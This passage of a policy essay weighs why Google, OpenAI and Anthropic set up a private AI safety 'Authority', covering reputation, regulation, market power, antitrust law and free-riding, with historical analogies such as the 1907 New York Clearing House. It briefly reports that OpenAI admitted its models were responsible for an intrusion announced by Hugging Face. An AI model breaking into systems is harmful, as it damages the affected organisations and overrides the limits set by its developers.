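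The signatories and the administration disagreed about what should follow. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the pledge only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". The pledge itself says that laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed much of the pledge but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

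### Reputation, regulation or market power

The companies' shared reputation gave them an obvious reason to act. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies, taken as a group, had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow development. At the White House, Huang said that "safety is how trust is earned", although two weeks earlier he had called dire predictions about AI irresponsible.

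But Hassabis published his proposal for the Authority two days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion and a week before OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, so the break-in that hurt the industry's reputation cannot have inspired it. At most, the scandal made an existing idea more urgent. The choice of companies is also odd if the aim is to protect a reputation that depends on the least careful developer. The three founders already had the best grades in the Future of Life Institute's index, and they would gain most by bringing in weaker performers such as xAI or Meta.

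The threat of regulation explains more, though it took an unusual form. Industries normally organise themselves to head off regulation when new rules seem likely. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic instead asked for a federal watchdog, and turned to a private one after the federal plan stalled. Congress was deadlocked, and House Speaker Mike Johnson called agreement on AI rules "elusive". Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes". The leading companies also had other ways to influence the administration. For example, OpenAI's president and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump.

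The companies may instead have been preparing for rules they expected eventually. The White House had made agreement within the industry the next step, so a private body could still lead to the federal one they had wanted. A private body would also let its founders write the first draft of any later law. All three chief executives preferred a single American system to separate rules in each state, and a standard already in use would help them argue for a single system.

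Aiden Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needed guardrails but objected to who would write them. According to 李, others fear that the Authority will become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open-weight models.

Large companies can gain from an expensive rule if it costs their smaller rivals proportionately more. Suppose testing and audits cost any developer $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, but one with $200 million would spend 10%. Open-weight developers would also struggle with rules that required them to fix faults after release, because they cannot recall downloaded copies.

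The published plans do not look designed to do this. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier and give open-source representatives seats on the board, and the Authority's first round of evaluations would leave out most of the founders' open-weight competitors. Exemption could still hurt a small company. Hassabis writes that being named a frontier developer "would carry significant prestige", and business customers might come to treat the Authority's approval as a requirement. And if the Authority doesn't raise its thresholds as ordinary models improve, start-ups will eventually have to undergo tests meant for the most dangerous models.

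Meta and Nvidia both opposed the executive order. Meta's opposition fits the suspicion of market power, since Meta is a competitor that did not help design the plan. But Nvidia sells chips to AI developers and would probably lose business in a slowdown, even if the rules treated every developer fairly. Both companies then signed a pledge with no penalties, so they seem to have objected more to a regulator with real powers than to safety standards themselves.

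Of the three motives, the expectation of eventual regulation best explains why the companies first approached the government and chose a model that depends on federal law. Concern for the industry's reputation probably explains why they hurried after July. There is less evidence that they set out to burden smaller rivals, although the Authority could have that effect whatever its founders intended.

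### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law usually permits competitors to agree on technical standards, and courts weigh the benefits of a standard against the harm to competition. A shared format for incident reports should raise few antitrust concerns. An agreement to delay new models is riskier because it directly limits what customers can buy.

A good motive may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule against members competing on price for work. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous designs. The court refused to consider whether that was true, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and an industry could not defend itself by arguing that competition was harmful. Developers that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.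 They might do better to present a delay as part of a specific safety test, with a fixed length and a clear purpose.

The White House pledge creates no law, so the president's signature would not by itself legalise an agreement that the signatories reached at their regular meetings. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had propped up petrol prices by jointly buying surplus supplies. The companies said that federal officials had known of the programme and approved it, but the court held that informal approval gave them no immunity.

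Under a 2004 act of Congress, a standards body that notifies the government of its work pays only actual damages, rather than triple damages, if it loses an antitrust case over its standards. To qualify, it has to be open to interested parties, balance their interests and offer a way to appeal. The law does not protect participating companies or cover discussions of prices. It would still give the Authority a reason to admit open-weight developers and smaller companies instead of leaving the rules to its three founders.

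A dispute over electrical conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings, shows why these safeguards matter. In 1980 an American fire-safety association was about to approve plastic conduit in its model building code. Steel producers recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by four votes. The leading steel producer said that plastic would be dangerous in a fire. A maker of plastic conduit sued that producer and won, and in 1988 the Supreme Court held that the steel producer had no immunity from antitrust law. The safety concern may have been partly genuine, but the people who voted had a financial interest in the result. An AI standards body that let closed-model developers decide whether open-weight models were safe would invite the same complaint.

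The founders could avoid much of this uncertainty if Congress passed a law like the one behind FINRA. The law could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law and have a federal agency approve them, so that the companies could not use the exemption to fix prices or keep out competitors. The founders give up both the exemption and the power to compel anyone to join by going ahead without the government.

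### The developers left outside

Developers that stay out of the Authority could free ride on its members' caution. Suppose three of the five developers in the earlier example form a body and buy the precaution, but people outside the industry still blame all five equally. Each member pays 10 and saves 18, for a net gain of 8. The two non-members gain the full 18 because they pay nothing.

Such a body is unlikely to keep three members. If one left and the other two continued, the one that left would be 12 better off than if nobody paid, instead of 8. The remaining two would each still be 2 better off, so they would have no reason to stop. Neither would then leave, because the other would lose 4 by continuing alone and would give up too. Without penalties, the largest body that can last in this example has two members, and even if all five joined at the start, three would have reason to leave.

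This would change only if staying out cost a developer more than 4 a year. Under federal law, a broker that stays out loses its business. Developers that stayed out of the Authority might face a milder penalty if customers, insurers or government departments required its certificate. The founders could not safely agree among themselves to shut out uncertified firms, but each customer could decide for itself whether to buy from them. An agency that bought only certified models would strengthen the Authority much as chemical manufacturers strengthened the distributors' association.

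The New York Clearing House shows how outsiders can endanger even a strict and well-run club. By the early twentieth century, the city's trust companies took deposits much as banks did but kept far less cash in reserve. Many cleared their cheques through a member bank. In 1903 the Clearing House told these companies to hold reserves that would rise to at least 10% of their deposits, and most gave up the clearing service instead.

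In October 1907 a failed attempt to corner the shares of a copper company cast suspicion on several bankers. The Clearing House examined the member banks connected with them, forced out some of their directors and promised to support the banks. Knickerbocker Trust, one of New York's largest trust companies, wasn't a member and got no such support. When the bank that cleared its cheques said it would stop, Knickerbocker's depositors withdrew about $8 million in a few hours, and the company suspended payments. Runs spread to other trust companies, and within days the Clearing House's own members were restricting cash withdrawals.

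The stricter rules of 1903 left the riskiest institutions outside the Clearing House, where they could still start a panic that hurt its members. The Authority could have the same problem if demanding standards keep careless developers away. It would also have less influence over them than the Clearing House had over the trust companies. Some trust companies accepted the Clearing House's conditions to get its clearing service, but a Chinese developer that gives its models away needs nothing from the Authority.
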